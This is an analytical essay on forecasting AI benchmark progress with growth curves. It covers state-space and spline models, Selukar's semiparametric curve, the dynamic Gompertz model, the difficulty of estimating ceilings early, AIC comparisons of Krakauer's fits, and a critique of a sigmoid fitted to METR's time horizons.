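When the forecast extends from four quarters to eight, the width of the Student's t interval grows from 2.4 to 4.2 on the logit scale, but the corresponding score interval narrows to between 93 and 99.9%. The forecaster is less certain about the state two years ahead than one year ahead. The score interval narrows only because the assumed ceiling compresses it.

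A local linear trend gives even less certain forecasts. Its central forecast extends the latest estimate of the slope. If a forecaster put all the weight on the last step, the forecast for quarter 9 would be 96.5% instead of 93.8%. Future shocks to the slope also accumulate, and for a forecast h quarters ahead they add the slope-shock variance times (h − 1)h(2h − 1)/6 to the forecast variance. This multiplier is 14 for four quarters and 140 for eight.

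### The link with smoothing splines

A cubic smoothing spline is a common way to draw a smooth curve through noisy points without choosing a formula. It minimises the sum of the squared distances between the curve and the points, plus a penalty for bending. A heavy penalty produces a nearly straight line, and a light one produces a curve that passes close to every point.

The spline is also the smoothed estimate from a local linear trend in which only the slope receives shocks. *Introduction to Dynamic Linear Models for Time Series Analysis* (2019) notes that the ratio of the slope-shock variance to the measurement variance acts as the smoothing parameter. A larger ratio corresponds to a lighter penalty on bending.

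This connection lets a forecaster set the amount of smoothing by choosing the variances that best explain the data, instead of adjusting the penalty until the curve looks right. As *Smoothing splines with some discontinuities* (2026) describes, the Kalman filter computes the likelihood of the variances, and the smoother computes the spline itself.

*State Space Emulation and Annealed Sequential Monte Carlo for High Dimensional Optimization* (2019) describes the cubic smoothing spline as a cubic polynomial between observations and a straight line outside them, so the spline can't bend after the last data point. If a forecaster fits it to logits, the straight line converts back to a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. The forecast is therefore an S-curve like the fixed logistic's, but it starts from a more recent estimate of the level and slope.

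### Selukar's semiparametric growth curve

In the model that Selukar proposed in 2025, the forecaster chooses an S-curve, and the fit can depart from it to follow the data. The method is *semiparametric*, meaning it combines a formula with a flexible part. An ordinary spline, by contrast, has no preferred shape.

Selukar starts from a fixed curve,

f(t) = constant + scale × G(t)

where G(t) is a standard growth shape such as a logistic or Gompertz that approaches 1. The state has two elements, the current level f(t) and the scale. Between dates t and t + h, the shape rises by Δ = G(t + h) − G(t), so the state equations are

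- new level = old level + scale × Δ
- new scale = old scale

The transition matrix has rows (1, Δ) and (0, 1), the same structure as in a local linear trend, except that the scale replaces the slope and the rise of the S-curve replaces elapsed time. So far this is only another way to write the fixed curve.

Selukar then adds random disturbances to both elements. Their covariance matrix is σ² times a matrix with rows (Δ³/3, Δ²/2) and (Δ²/2, Δ). The scale changes at random, with a variance of σ²Δ over the interval. The level accumulates those changes, which gives it an extra variance of σ²Δ³/3. The two disturbances are correlated because a change in the scale also moves the level, which accounts for the Δ²/2 entries.

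The same matrices, with elapsed time instead of Δ, define the cubic spline model in *Bayesian Inference for State Space Models* (2016). Selukar's fit is therefore a cubic smoothing spline against progress along the S-curve instead of time. When G(t) is t, it is the same as an ordinary cubic smoothing spline against time. Selukar presents the matrix as a simplification of an earlier method, whose exact disturbance variance is hard to derive for most growth curves. For exponential growth and decay, where the exact form is known, the simplified and exact versions gave closely matching curves on many real and simulated datasets.

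Measuring time this way lets the fit depart from the S-curve where the curve is steep, but hardly at all where it is flat. The logistic through the first and last invented scores rises by 0.104 between quarters 5 and 6, and by 0.024 between quarters 9 and 10. The variance of the disturbance to the scale is therefore about four times larger in the earlier interval. The variance of the disturbance to the level depends on the cube of Δ, so it is about 80 times larger.

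If σ² is zero, there are no disturbances and the scale stays constant. Every change in the level then equals the scale times the rise in G, so the fit is exactly the fixed curve. An estimate of σ² near zero indicates that the data follow the chosen formula closely. But the size of σ² depends on the units of the data, so a value that is large for one series may be small for another.

### Tractors and bacteria

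Selukar first applies the model to the number of tractors registered in Greece from 1961 to 2006, using base-10 logarithms. The state-space form of the fixed logistic gives the same fit as nonlinear least squares applied directly to the curve:

f(t) = 3.605 + 1.844 / (1 + 1.398e^(−0.104t))

where t is years since 1961. Converted back from logarithms, the curve starts at about 24,000 tractors, reaches 266,000 in 2006 and has a ceiling of 281,000.

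When Selukar allowed disturbances, the estimate of σ² was 99.77, far from zero, so the data departed from the logistic. The growth constant rose only from 0.104 to 0.109, but the constant that sets the timing fell from 1.398 to 0.324. That moves the midpoint of the underlying S-curve from 1964 to about 1951, ten years before the data begin. Selukar warns that these constants lose their usual meaning once the fit departs from the formula. A forecaster who wants the date of fastest growth has to read it from the fitted curve.

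The estimated measurement variance was 0.000 in the flexible fit and 0.0003 in the fixed logistic fit, so the flexible curve passes almost exactly through every data point. It describes the history of Greek tractors better, but this is not evidence that it would forecast them better, and Selukar did not test its forecasts on later data.

The second example uses 12 cultures of the same strain of *E. coli*, measured every half hour for 23 hours. Selukar fitted an average growth curve with separate deviations for each culture, first using a fixed Gompertz and then a more flexible semiparametric one. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, and lower values are better. The semiparametric version scored −312.63, clearly better than the fixed Gompertz at −299.95.

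The two average curves also levelled off at quite different heights. A forecast's apparent ceiling can therefore depend on whether the fit is fixed or flexible, even when both start from the same Gompertz shape and the same data. The BIC can be used to judge which model better describes the measurements, but not to confirm a ceiling that lies beyond them. Selukar also had 12 repeated runs, whereas a frontier series is a single run that nobody can repeat.

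Flexibility was not always useful. Selukar then analysed six combinations of bacterial strain and growth medium. The estimate of σ² was between 102 and 793 in five of them and practically zero in the sixth, where the model reduced to a fixed Richards curve. The same method can therefore detect both cases if there are enough data.

### Past the last observation

After the last data point, there are no more surprises to move the estimate. The future disturbances average zero, so the expected scale stays at its latest value. The forecast is

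latest level + latest scale × (G(t) − G(T))

where T is the date of the last observation. Selukar's forecast therefore follows the remaining rise of the chosen S-curve, stretched or shrunk by the latest scale.

The logistic through the first and last invented scores has covered 66% of its rise by quarter 5, leaving 34%. If the latest scale is 1, the forecast approaches 66 + 34 = 100%. It approaches 93% if recent results have lowered the scale to 0.8, and 107%, an impossible benchmark score, if they have raised it to 1.2. The model always gives the forecast a ceiling, but that ceiling can exceed 100%. Fitting the model to logits would prevent impossible scores, but the forecast would then follow an S-curve in logits, whose ceiling converts to a score below 100%.

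The uncertainty also has a limit. Future disturbances add a variance of σ²Δ³/3 to the level, where Δ is the rise of the S-curve since the last observation. In this example Δ is at most 0.34, so the added variance is at most 0.0131σ², and more than half of that maximum accumulates within four quarters. Error in the latest level and scale adds to the total, but its effect is also bounded because Δ is. In an ordinary spline, Δ is elapsed time, so the variance grows without limit.

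A bounded variance is reasonable if progress will level off along the chosen curve. If it won't, the interval is too narrow, especially when the curve is nearly flat. For example, a forecaster who mistakes a temporary plateau for the top of an S-curve gets a flat forecast with a narrow interval. The usual calculation also treats the estimated speed and midpoint of the S-curve as known, which narrows the interval further. Selukar's fit is flexible within the data but, like a fixed curve, assumes saturation beyond them.

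### The dynamic Gompertz model

The dynamic Gompertz model puts the flexibility in the growth rate instead of the level. On a Gompertz curve, the proportional growth rate shrinks by the same percentage each period, so its logarithm falls along a straight line. Harvey and Kattuman's 2020 paper *Time Series Models Based on Growth Curves with Applications to Forecasting Coronavirus* let that line drift over time so that the model could forecast epidemics whose course changed as people altered their behaviour and governments imposed lockdowns.

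If Y_t is the cumulative number of cases on day t, the growth rate is λ_t = (Y_t − Y_{t−1})/Y_{t−1}. Harvey and Kattuman (2021), in *A farewell to R*, recommend this version of the model for tracking an epidemic:

- observation: ln λ_t = δ_t + ε_t
- level: δ_t = δ_{t−1} + γ_{t−1}
- slope: γ_t = γ_{t−1} + ζ_t

This is a local linear trend for the logarithm of the growth rate, without shocks to the level. If the slope shocks ζ have zero variance, the slope is constant, and a negative slope gives the ordinary Gompertz curve.

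For England on 4 February 2021, Harvey and Kattuman estimated δ at −5.433 and the slope γ at −0.046. Cumulative cases were therefore growing by about 0.44% a day, and that rate was shrinking by 4.5% a day. If both estimates held, the total would rise by only about another 10% before levelling off. If γ were −0.02, the total would rise by about 24%. The implied ceiling therefore changes whenever the estimate of γ does, and it exists only while γ is negative. When γ is zero, growth is exponential. When γ is above zero, the growth rate itself rises, and Harvey and Kattuman advise against extending the forecast.

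A larger ratio of slope-shock variance to measurement variance lets the slope respond faster to a change in policy but makes forecasts less stable. Harvey and Kattuman suggest a default ratio of 0.005 for daily epidemic data. That default comes from experience with coronavirus data, so there is no particular reason to use it for AI benchmarks.

The model is intended for short forecasts. In *Forecasting epidemic trajectories*, Ashby, Harvey and colleagues (2026) forecast daily cases in the South African province of Gauteng for the fourteen days from 20 April 2021, as a new wave was beginning. The average error was 13.9% over the first seven days and 27% over all fourteen. When a new wave makes the slope clearly positive, they restart the cumulative count from zero at the beginning of the wave. They also caution that the model's forecast bands are not calibrated prediction intervals, so a band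 labelled 68% may not contain 68% of outcomes.

Estimating the Gompertz ceiling makes sense in an epidemic, where it is unknown, but the model does not use a benchmark's known maximum. The growth rates between the five invented scores are 40, 46, 22 and 32% per quarter. A straight line through the logarithms of these rates, which is the model with no slope shocks, forecasts a score of 134% in quarter 9. The growth rates are falling, but too slowly to keep the score below 100%.

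### Flat stretches and fits that fall

A more basic problem is that the dynamic Gompertz model takes the logarithm of the growth rate, which is undefined when the growth rate is zero. A frontier series has zero growth in any period without a new record. In the index series for reasoning models, that was 9 of the 21 months from October 2024 to June 2026. At daily intervals, almost every growth rate would be zero.

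None of the simple fixes for flat months works well. Treating them as missing drops the periods without progress, which biases the growth rate upward. Adding a small constant to every rise makes the result depend on the constant. A very small rise causes almost as much trouble as no rise. Going from 66.0% to 66.1% gives a log growth rate of −6.5, while the four log growth rates in the invented series lie between −0.8 and −1.5. Combining the data into quarters would remove every flat period from the index series but leave only seven growth rates.

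Harvey and Kattuman suggest modelling the number of new cases with a negative binomial distribution, which allows zeros, when cases are few. A forecaster could model the number of newly solved benchmark questions the same way. Only differences between values of the Epoch Capabilities Index are meaningful, so its proportional growth rate depends on where Epoch AI placed the zero. The dynamic Gompertz is therefore the wrong model for the index, even when it has no flat stretches.

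Random walks and local linear trends on the logit scale can handle flat periods, because a step of zero is an ordinary value. But they also allow the state to fall, and a frontier series can't fall because it tracks the best score so far. The random walk fitted to the invented scores gives about a 2% chance of a decline in the next quarter. In Selukar's fits, the average curve for the bacterial strain with the most deleted genes rose to a peak and then fell in two of the three growth media, which is plausible for bacteria.

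A forecaster can use a spline constrained not to fall, or can treat the state as the ability of the newest leading models, which may fall short of the record. In the second approach, the forecaster simulates many future paths for that ability, converts them to scores and keeps the highest score reached so far on each path, starting from the current record. Every simulated frontier then stays flat or rises, as the real one does.

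## Can the ceiling be estimated before progress slows?

Every forecast from the five invented scores so far took the ceiling as given, except the dynamic Gompertz forecast, which was an impossible 134%. Estimating the ceiling from the scores themselves rarely works before the inflection point, because a logistic in its early phase differs from an exponential by less than the usual measurement error.

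### Why an early logistic hides its ceiling

Far below its ceiling, the logistic K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) is close to the exponential

E(t) = K × e^(r(t − m))

Dividing the logistic by this exponential gives

p(t)/E(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − m))) = 1 − p(t)/K

The percentage by which the logistic falls below the exponential therefore equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. The logistic is 5% below the exponential at 5% of the ceiling and 50% below it at half the ceiling.

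On a benchmark with a ceiling of 100%, a logistic at a score of 5% is about a quarter of a percentage point below the exponential it approximates at low scores. With 200 questions, sampling error at that score has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, six times the gap. In practice the gap is even harder to detect, because the forecaster has to fit the exponential too. An exponential drawn through the logistic's values at 1% and 5% stays within 0.8% of the logistic's value between those two scores.

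In the formula, the ceiling is the current level divided by the shortfall, so a small error in the shortfall can change the ceiling a lot. Suppose the level is 5 and the true shortfall is 5%, so the ceiling is 100. If noise changes the estimated shortfall to 8%, the estimated ceiling is 63. If the estimated shortfall is 2%, the estimated ceiling is 250, and if it is zero, there is no ceiling. This is why METR warns that a logistic fitted to its time horizons could "yield wildly different asymptotes".

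Early data determine the growth rate r and the product K × e^(−rm), which sets the height of the early exponential. They can't separate the ceiling K from the midpoint m. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by ln(2)/r leaves the early curve almost unchanged, and with r = 0.5 per quarter, that delay is only 1.4 quarters. Three logistics that all start out close to e^(0.5t), with ceilings of 100, 200 and 1,000, reach 6.9, 7.1 and 7.3 after four quarters and 97, 187 and 749 after sixteen.

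More data from the same part of the curve does little to pin down the ceiling. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook simulated a logistic with a ceiling of 1, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and tried to recover the ceiling from 16 random points. When all the points were left of the midpoint, the fitting software failed to find an answer. When the points extended to where the curve reaches 88% of its ceiling, the fits converged, but the estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. Extending the points to 95% of the ceiling narrowed the range to 0.90–1.18. These are the extremes of many runs, so a typical estimate would be closer to 1. A reader of Cook's post tried 10,000 points from the left tail, which determined the growth rate to within about 10% but left the ceiling and midpoint poorly determined.

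*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports the same pattern for a logistic model of population growth. Data from the early and middle phases of growth identify the ceiling in principle, but its confidence region is extremely wide.

Estimating the ceiling from early data, even in principle, depends on the curve being exactly logistic. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) model growth with one term that drives it and a damping term that slows it. In a logistic, the damping grows in proportion to the level from the beginning, so it slightly affects even early data. But damping can also start late, as in their example of an S-curve that is purely exponential until it reaches half its ceiling. Even infinitely many perfect measurements from the first half of that climb would not reveal the ceiling. *Why sigmoids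 are so hard to predict* makes the same point, that the damping term "might be actually invisible in the initial data". Fitting a logistic to such data would still produce a ceiling, but the estimate would come from the assumed formula.

### The invented scores with a free ceiling

The five invented scores barely constrain the ceiling, even though they go up to 66%, which is past the midpoint of a logistic with a ceiling of 100%. For each ceiling in the table, the other two constants minimise the sum of squared errors. The likelihoods assume a sampling error of 3.5 points per score.

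| Assumed ceiling | Typical miss | Likelihood relative to the best row | Forecast for quarter 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.1 points | 0.57 | 78% |
| 100% | 1.4 points | 0.94 | 93% |
| 200% | 1.3 points | 1.00 | 135% |
| none (exponential) | 1.6 points | 0.82 | 204% |

An impossible ceiling of 200% fits slightly better than one of 100%, and the worst-fitting of the four ceilings is still more than half as likely as the best. However, the forecasts range from 78% to 204%.

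Knowing the ceiling removes most of this difficulty. A forecaster who fixes the ceiling at 100% needs to estimate only the speed and the midpoint, which both affect the early part of the curve. If the forecaster instead audits the questions and estimates a ceiling between 90% and 97%, the forecast for quarter 9 is between 86% and 91%.

Models can score above the ceiling that an audit suggests, though. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The website LabIndex reports an estimate by Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions may be invalid, which suggests a ceiling of about 92%. But a model can still choose the answer marked correct on an invalid question. Guessing alone would match the key on a quarter of these questions and raise the attainable score to 94%. The best models now score about 96%, so if the 8% estimate is right, they match the key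 on more than half of the invalid questions. They may have learned the same misconceptions as the question writers or seen the answers in training, or the audit may have counted too many questions as invalid. Human performance would have been a worse guide to the ceiling, since LabIndex reports that expert validators scored 81.3% on the same set.

### Quantities with no known ceiling

METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index have no built-in maximum, so the ceiling of an S-curve fitted to either must be estimated from the data or assumed by the forecaster. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) therefore needed an estimated or assumed ceiling when it fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and concluded that the inflection point had already passed.

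Sandberg and colleagues find that, before the real inflection point, such fits usually place it close to the present, and the estimated ceiling tends to drift towards twice the current level. The two errors go together because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. In their simulation of a contagion, the estimated inflection point kept moving later as the forecast date advanced, until the real one arrived.

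Twice the current level is a defensible guess for someone who knows nothing else. If the chance that the ceiling exceeds x times the current level is 1/x, a standard way to express ignorance of scale, the median is twice the current level, and there is a 10% chance that the ceiling is at least ten times as high. Sandberg and colleagues often saw real ceilings far above the estimates, so they recommend treating an estimate made before the inflection point as a lower bound. If growth meets strong resistance early on, the estimate is better treated as an upper bound.

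A rule of thumb from early work on the pandemic is that logistic forecasts become reliable once the level passes a third of the ceiling. The rule is circular when the ceiling is itself an estimate. If that estimate is too low, the forecaster will believe the level has passed a third of the true ceiling long before it has. Sandberg and colleagues would trust the rule only where independent evidence sets the ceiling, and even then they would want to know whether the curve is symmetric.

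### Krakauer's fits to five benchmarks

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a study of whether AI has a single general ability, Krakauer (2026) fitted a straight line, a logistic and a Gompertz to the frontier series of real scores on each of five benchmarks. The scores come mostly from the companies' own reports and cover models released from February 2019 to December 2025. Each S-curve had four constants, which are normally the ceiling, speed, midpoint and a lower level.

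Besides GPQA Diamond and MMLU, the benchmarks were GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming problems). The table gives the number of points in each frontier series and the AIC of each fit.

| Benchmark | Points | Line | Gompertz | Logistic | Fitted ceiling | Krakauer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 27.0 | 26.1 | 25.9 | 94% | logistic |
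| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 29.6 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 92% | logistic |
| HumanEval | 10 | 37.0 | 34.7 | 35.8 | 104% | Gompertz |
| GSM8K | 10 | 43.5 | 45.0 | 44.3 | – | line |
| MATH | 9 | 36.0 | 44.8 | 43.5 | – | line |

AIC, the Akaike information criterion, works like the BIC, so lower values are better, but its penalty for extra constants is different:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of fitted constants in the model, and L is the highest likelihood of the data under the model. Each extra constant adds 2 to the AIC, and only differences in AIC between models matter. If one model's AIC is higher than another's by d, its support relative to the other is e^(−d/2).

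Most of these differences are small. For MMLU, the Gompertz has 90% as much support as the logistic, and the straight line has 58%. For GPQA Diamond, the logistic and the Gompertz are 0.1 apart. These two curves differ mainly in how they approach the ceiling, so the data don't settle how scores will approach it, which a forecaster would need to know. The only two large differences involve the straight line, which is 12.9 worse than the logistic for GPQA Diamond and 7.5 better for MATH.

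The line's 7.5-point AIC lead on MATH is odd. Near its inflection point, an S-curve with a free lower level and a very high ceiling is practically a straight line, so the best logistic should fit at least as closely as the line. Its two additional constants could then worsen its AIC by at most 4. The larger gap suggests that the fitting procedure stopped before finding the best logistic, or that limits on the constants excluded it. Cook ran into this kind of difficulty, and it makes the line's lead on MATH hard to interpret.

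### Correcting AIC for short series

AIC's penalty of 2 per constant is an approximation for large samples. In a short series, a curve with four constants can follow the noise in seven points quite closely, and the penalty is too small to make up for it. The usual correction adds

2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

where n is the number of data points. For MMLU, with seven points, this adds 20 to each S-curve and 3 to the line. Krakauer reports only the uncorrected values, so the following figures apply the correction to them.

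The result depends on whether k includes the error variance, which the fit also estimates. The usual convention for least-squares fits is to count it, which gives the S-curves five constants and the line three. The table shows the result both ways, using the better of the two S-curves for each benchmark. It leaves Krakauer's own AIC values unchanged, because counting the variance would shift them all by the same amount.

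| Benchmark | S-curve, variance not counted | Line, variance not counted | S-curve, variance counted | Line, variance counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.9 | 30.0 | 85.9 | 35.0 |
| GSM8K | 52.3 | 45.2 | 59.3 | 47.5 |
| MATH | 53.5 | 38.0 | 63.5 | 40.8 |
| HumanEval | 42.7 | 38.7 | 49.7 | 41.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30.0 | 32.0 | 46.7 | 35.6 |

The straight line now wins on MMLU and HumanEval whether or not the variance counts as a parameter. On GPQA Diamond, the logistic still wins by 2.0 if the variance isn't counted, but loses by 11.1 if it is. The winner there depends on a counting convention, which suggests that eight points are too few for a curve with this many constants. The correction also assumes a linear model, so it is only approximate for curves.

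AIC also assumes independent errors, which a frontier series does not have. Each record has to beat the one before it, so a lucky high score keeps later models that did slightly worse out of the series, and every point depends on the earlier ones. The seven to ten points therefore carry less information than the same number of independent measurements would, and neither version of AIC accounts for this.

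Even if AIC clearly favored one curve, that would not establish the ceiling, because AIC estimates how well a model would predict new data from the same process over the same range of dates. A forecaster needs predictions for later dates, where two curves with equal AIC can differ widely.

### Did later scores pass the fitted ceilings?

Scores on GPQA Diamond have passed Krakauer's fitted ceiling of 92%. The six models that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares in September 2026 score between 92.6% and 96.0%. In independent tests, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* puts GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came out in February 2026, after Krakauer's data ended but two months before the date on the paper.

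A miss of four points means that the best model fails on about 7 questions, fewer than half of the roughly 16 that the fitted ceiling implies. Chance in the choice of the 198 questions cannot account for the gap, because the fitted ceiling and the later scores refer to the same questions. That kind of chance would produce about the standard error of 2.6 points that Epoch AI attaches to its score of 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Differences in how the test is run can account for the gap. LabIndex quotes a score of 94.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 1.3 points below Vals AI's figure, but both are above 92%.

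This failure occurred even though progress had already slowed and the benchmark has a known maximum, which limits how wrong any estimate can be. By May 2026 Epoch AI was calling GPQA clearly saturated, so the logistic fit correctly predicted that scores would level off but put the ceiling at the wrong level.

The 94% ceiling for MMLU is hard to test because companies have largely stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models have scored above 90% and that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score. Developers are likely to leave any benchmark near saturation for harder tests, just when new scores could check a fitted ceiling.

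HumanEval's fitted ceiling of 104% is recognizably too high even without later data, since no model can solve more than 100% of the problems. Krakauer reads it as a sign that the scores had not yet saturated. It also shows that the data did not determine the ceiling, just as a 200% ceiling fits the invented scores slightly better than a 100% ceiling does.

### The case for a bend

A straight line or an exponential is still not a safe forecast for a benchmark score. A line has the best corrected AIC for MATH, but across all the models in Krakauer's data, MATH scores rose by an average of 34 points a year. At that pace, a score of 90% would reach 100% in three and a half months, so the line has to fail soon.

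Splained's *Large language models are not improving exponentially* makes this argument against charts by Ethan Mollick, a management professor who fitted exponentials to four benchmarks. On GDPval, which compares AI's work on professional tasks with that of human experts, his exponential fitted five scores closely but was due to pass 100% around 21 April 2026. On GPQA Diamond, his exponential overestimated the score of each of the latest eight models. Such consistent overestimates are evidence that the scores were already falling below an exponential trend, and detecting them doesn't require an estimate of the ceiling.

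The straight line won the corrected comparison largely because Krakauer's S-curves estimated both end levels from the data. On HumanEval, both levels are known in advance, because a model that can't program scores 0% and the maximum is 100%. A Gompertz with those levels fixed has two constants, the same number as the line, so the penalties cancel whether or not the variance counts as another constant. Without penalties, Krakauer's free Gompertz beats the line by 6.3, so the fixed version would still win if fixing the levels worsened its fit by less than that. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing scores 25%, the corresponding margin for a logistic is 16.9.

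The argument is much weaker for a quantity without a known maximum. Even if no growth lasts forever, we can't infer from that when growth will stop or at what level. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* points out that an exponential need not turn into an S-curve just when someone analyses it. It cites the *World Energy Outlook*, whose forecasters kept expecting the growth of solar power to level off while it continued at the same rate.

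### Putting a prior on the ceiling

A forecaster can compromise between fixing the ceiling and leaving it free by using a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the forecaster believes about the ceiling before looking at the data. The forecaster lists possible ceilings with a probability for each, fits the rest of the curve under each one, and multiplies each probability by the likelihood of that fit. The forecaster then rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the updated probabilities, and uses them to weight the forecasts when combining them.

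With the invented scores, the likelihoods in the earlier table lie between 0.57 and 1, so the updated probabilities will stay close to the original ones until scores arrive from the upper part of the curve. A forecaster who starts out considering ceilings of 80% and 100% equally likely ends up giving them probabilities of 38% and 62%. The impossible 200% ceiling gets no weight despite its better fit, because its prior probability is zero.

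For a benchmark, the prior can combine several kinds of outside evidence. The ceiling can't be above 100% or, apart from measurement error, below the current record. An audit suggests where it is likely to be within those limits, though GPQA Diamond is a reason not to rule out higher values. If the audit finds 6% of the questions faulty, a reasonable prior might peak near 94% and still give some weight to everything from 90% to 100%. With that prior, the forecasts from the invented scores lie between 86% and 93%.

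Knowing the growth rate can also help, because the growth rate and the ceiling partly compensate for each other in the fit. Sandberg and colleagues simulated five noisy points from before the midpoint of a logistic with a ceiling of 1, and repeated this 500 times. Their average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they did not know the growth rate and 1.04 when they did. This improvement is less impressive than it looks, because their prior for the ceiling was uniform between 0 and 2, so its mean was already the correct value of 1.

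Without a known maximum, two forecasters with different but reasonable priors can estimate very different ceilings. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four shapes for the growth of AI ability, one of which levels off, finds that the data hardly favour any of them, and concludes: "Your priors rule here." When the prior matters this much, a forecaster should publish it with the forecast and show how the result changes under a different one. Theodore Modis, who has written on the weaknesses of S-curves, suggests fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest ceiling. This counteracts the tendency to underestimate ceilings, but it produces a deliberately high estimate with no probability attached.

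## What happened to the S-curve fitted to METR's time horizons?

In February 2026 Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons and concluded that growth had begun to slow in June 2025. Their curve levels off a little above three hours. METR had measured a model with a longer horizon than that seven weeks before the paper appeared, and by November 2026 the longest horizons were about twelve times the curve's upper limit.

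### METR's reasons for choosing an exponential

In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues compared three curves fitted to the time horizons of 12 frontier models. The exponential had an R² of at least 0.96, so it accounted for at least 96% of the variation. A straight line through the untransformed horizons fitted poorly, as did a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

They also considered curves with more constants, but expected that with 12 points these would fit the noise rather than improve the forecast. One was a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows. It includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it can never fit worse. The same is true of a logistic with a free ceiling, because a logistic with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential.

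For this reason, METR's statement on its results page that a logistic is "a poor fit" is too strong. The paper's argument that early data cannot reveal a plateau is better.

Ge and colleagues objected that METR had plotted only the linear and hyperbolic alternatives and had dismissed the logistic without showing numbers. They also took METR to claim that a fitted logistic has its inflection point far in the future, but the current version of METR's paper contains no such estimate.

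### A sigmoid with its inflection point in June 2025

Ge and colleagues fitted the three-constant logistic, which they call a sigmoid, to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They minimised the squared distance between the curve and each horizon. The inflection point was 6 June 2025. Progress since the first reasoning model, in September 2024, lay on the nearly straight middle part of the curve.

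They do not state the ceiling, but it can be estimated because a logistic reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's estimates of 92 minutes for o3, released in April, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve therefore passes close to 100 minutes at the inflection point in early June, and its ceiling is about 200 minutes. METR's paper gives o3 a slightly longer horizon, 110 minutes, which would put the ceiling nearer 220.

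A logistic curve has an inflection point when the vertical axis shows minutes, but not when the axis is logarithmic, because its slope then falls from the start. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can say whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" without a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists. Minutes of human working time are easy to interpret, but there is no reason to think that going from 100 to 110 minutes is as large an advance as going from 1 to 11.

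### Multiplying base ability by reasoning

The paper's second model offers a mechanism. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two things: the ability of the base model, which comes mainly from size and training data, and a boost from training the model to reason at length before it answers. In symbols,

horizon = γ₁ × b(t) × (1 + γ₂ × r(t))

where b(t) and r(t) are the base and reasoning abilities at date t, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. For models without reasoning, r is zero. In the main version, b and r are both sigmoids.

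The fit puts the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024, ten weeks after the first reasoning model came out, and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. Ge and colleagues infer that gains from base models were slowing when reasoning took over, and that gains from reasoning would soon slow too. Their projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. The paper therefore contains two different plateaus, with the second model's about a year later than the single sigmoid's.

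Kwa and colleagues at METR had raised a similar possibility, that training models to act as agents might give a one-time boost, after which growth in the horizon would slow. They thought it more likely that such training would speed up the long-run trend.

Ge and colleagues support their model with a theorem about multiplying several sigmoids of equal steepness whose midpoints are evenly spaced. Well before the first midpoint, the product grows exponentially, at the combined rate of all its components. As each component levels off, the growth rate falls by that component's share. After the last midpoint, the product stays at or above a quarter of its maximum.

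For example, if two components have midpoints at times 4 and 8 and each initially grows at a rate of 1, the growth rate of their product falls continuously, from 1.98 at time 0 to 1.00 at time 6 and 0.02 at time 12. METR's measurements since 2019 show a steady or rising rate, so the theorem's model does not describe them well. Growth can speed up in the fitted model because its reasoning factor starts at 1 instead of near zero and applies only to the later AI models.

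The theorem assumes a fixed list of components, each with its own ceiling, so progress must stop once the last one has levelled off. It provides no evidence about how many components there will be, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model must plateau unless another breakthrough arrives.

### Why the error table favours the sigmoid

The paper also tries two other shapes for b and r, an exponential and a B-spline. A B-spline is a flexible curve made of smoothly joined polynomial pieces, and this one has six adjustable coefficients for each of the two abilities. The table gives the mean squared error of every fit and, in the last column, its square root, which is a typical miss in minutes.

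| Curve | What it was fitted to | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | horizons in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, sigmoids | successes and failures on tasks | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, B-splines | successes and failures on tasks | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, exponentials | successes and failures on tasks | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

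The single sigmoid has by far the lowest error in the table, but it is also the only curve fitted by minimising that error. METR minimised errors in the logarithms, so a factor-of-two error counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. The model in the last row is an exponential like METR's when γ₂ is zero, so if both were fitted by the same criterion, its error could not be larger than METR's. It is more than eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted the model to something else.

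Squared error in minutes also depends almost entirely on the latest models. A 20% miss adds 751 to the sum of squares for GPT-5 (137 minutes), 3 for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 (8.6 minutes) and practically nothing for GPT-2 (2 seconds). A curve that gave all five models released before 2024 a horizon of zero would add less than 7 to the mean squared error, even though eight of the twelve doublings between GPT-2 and GPT-5 had happened by then.

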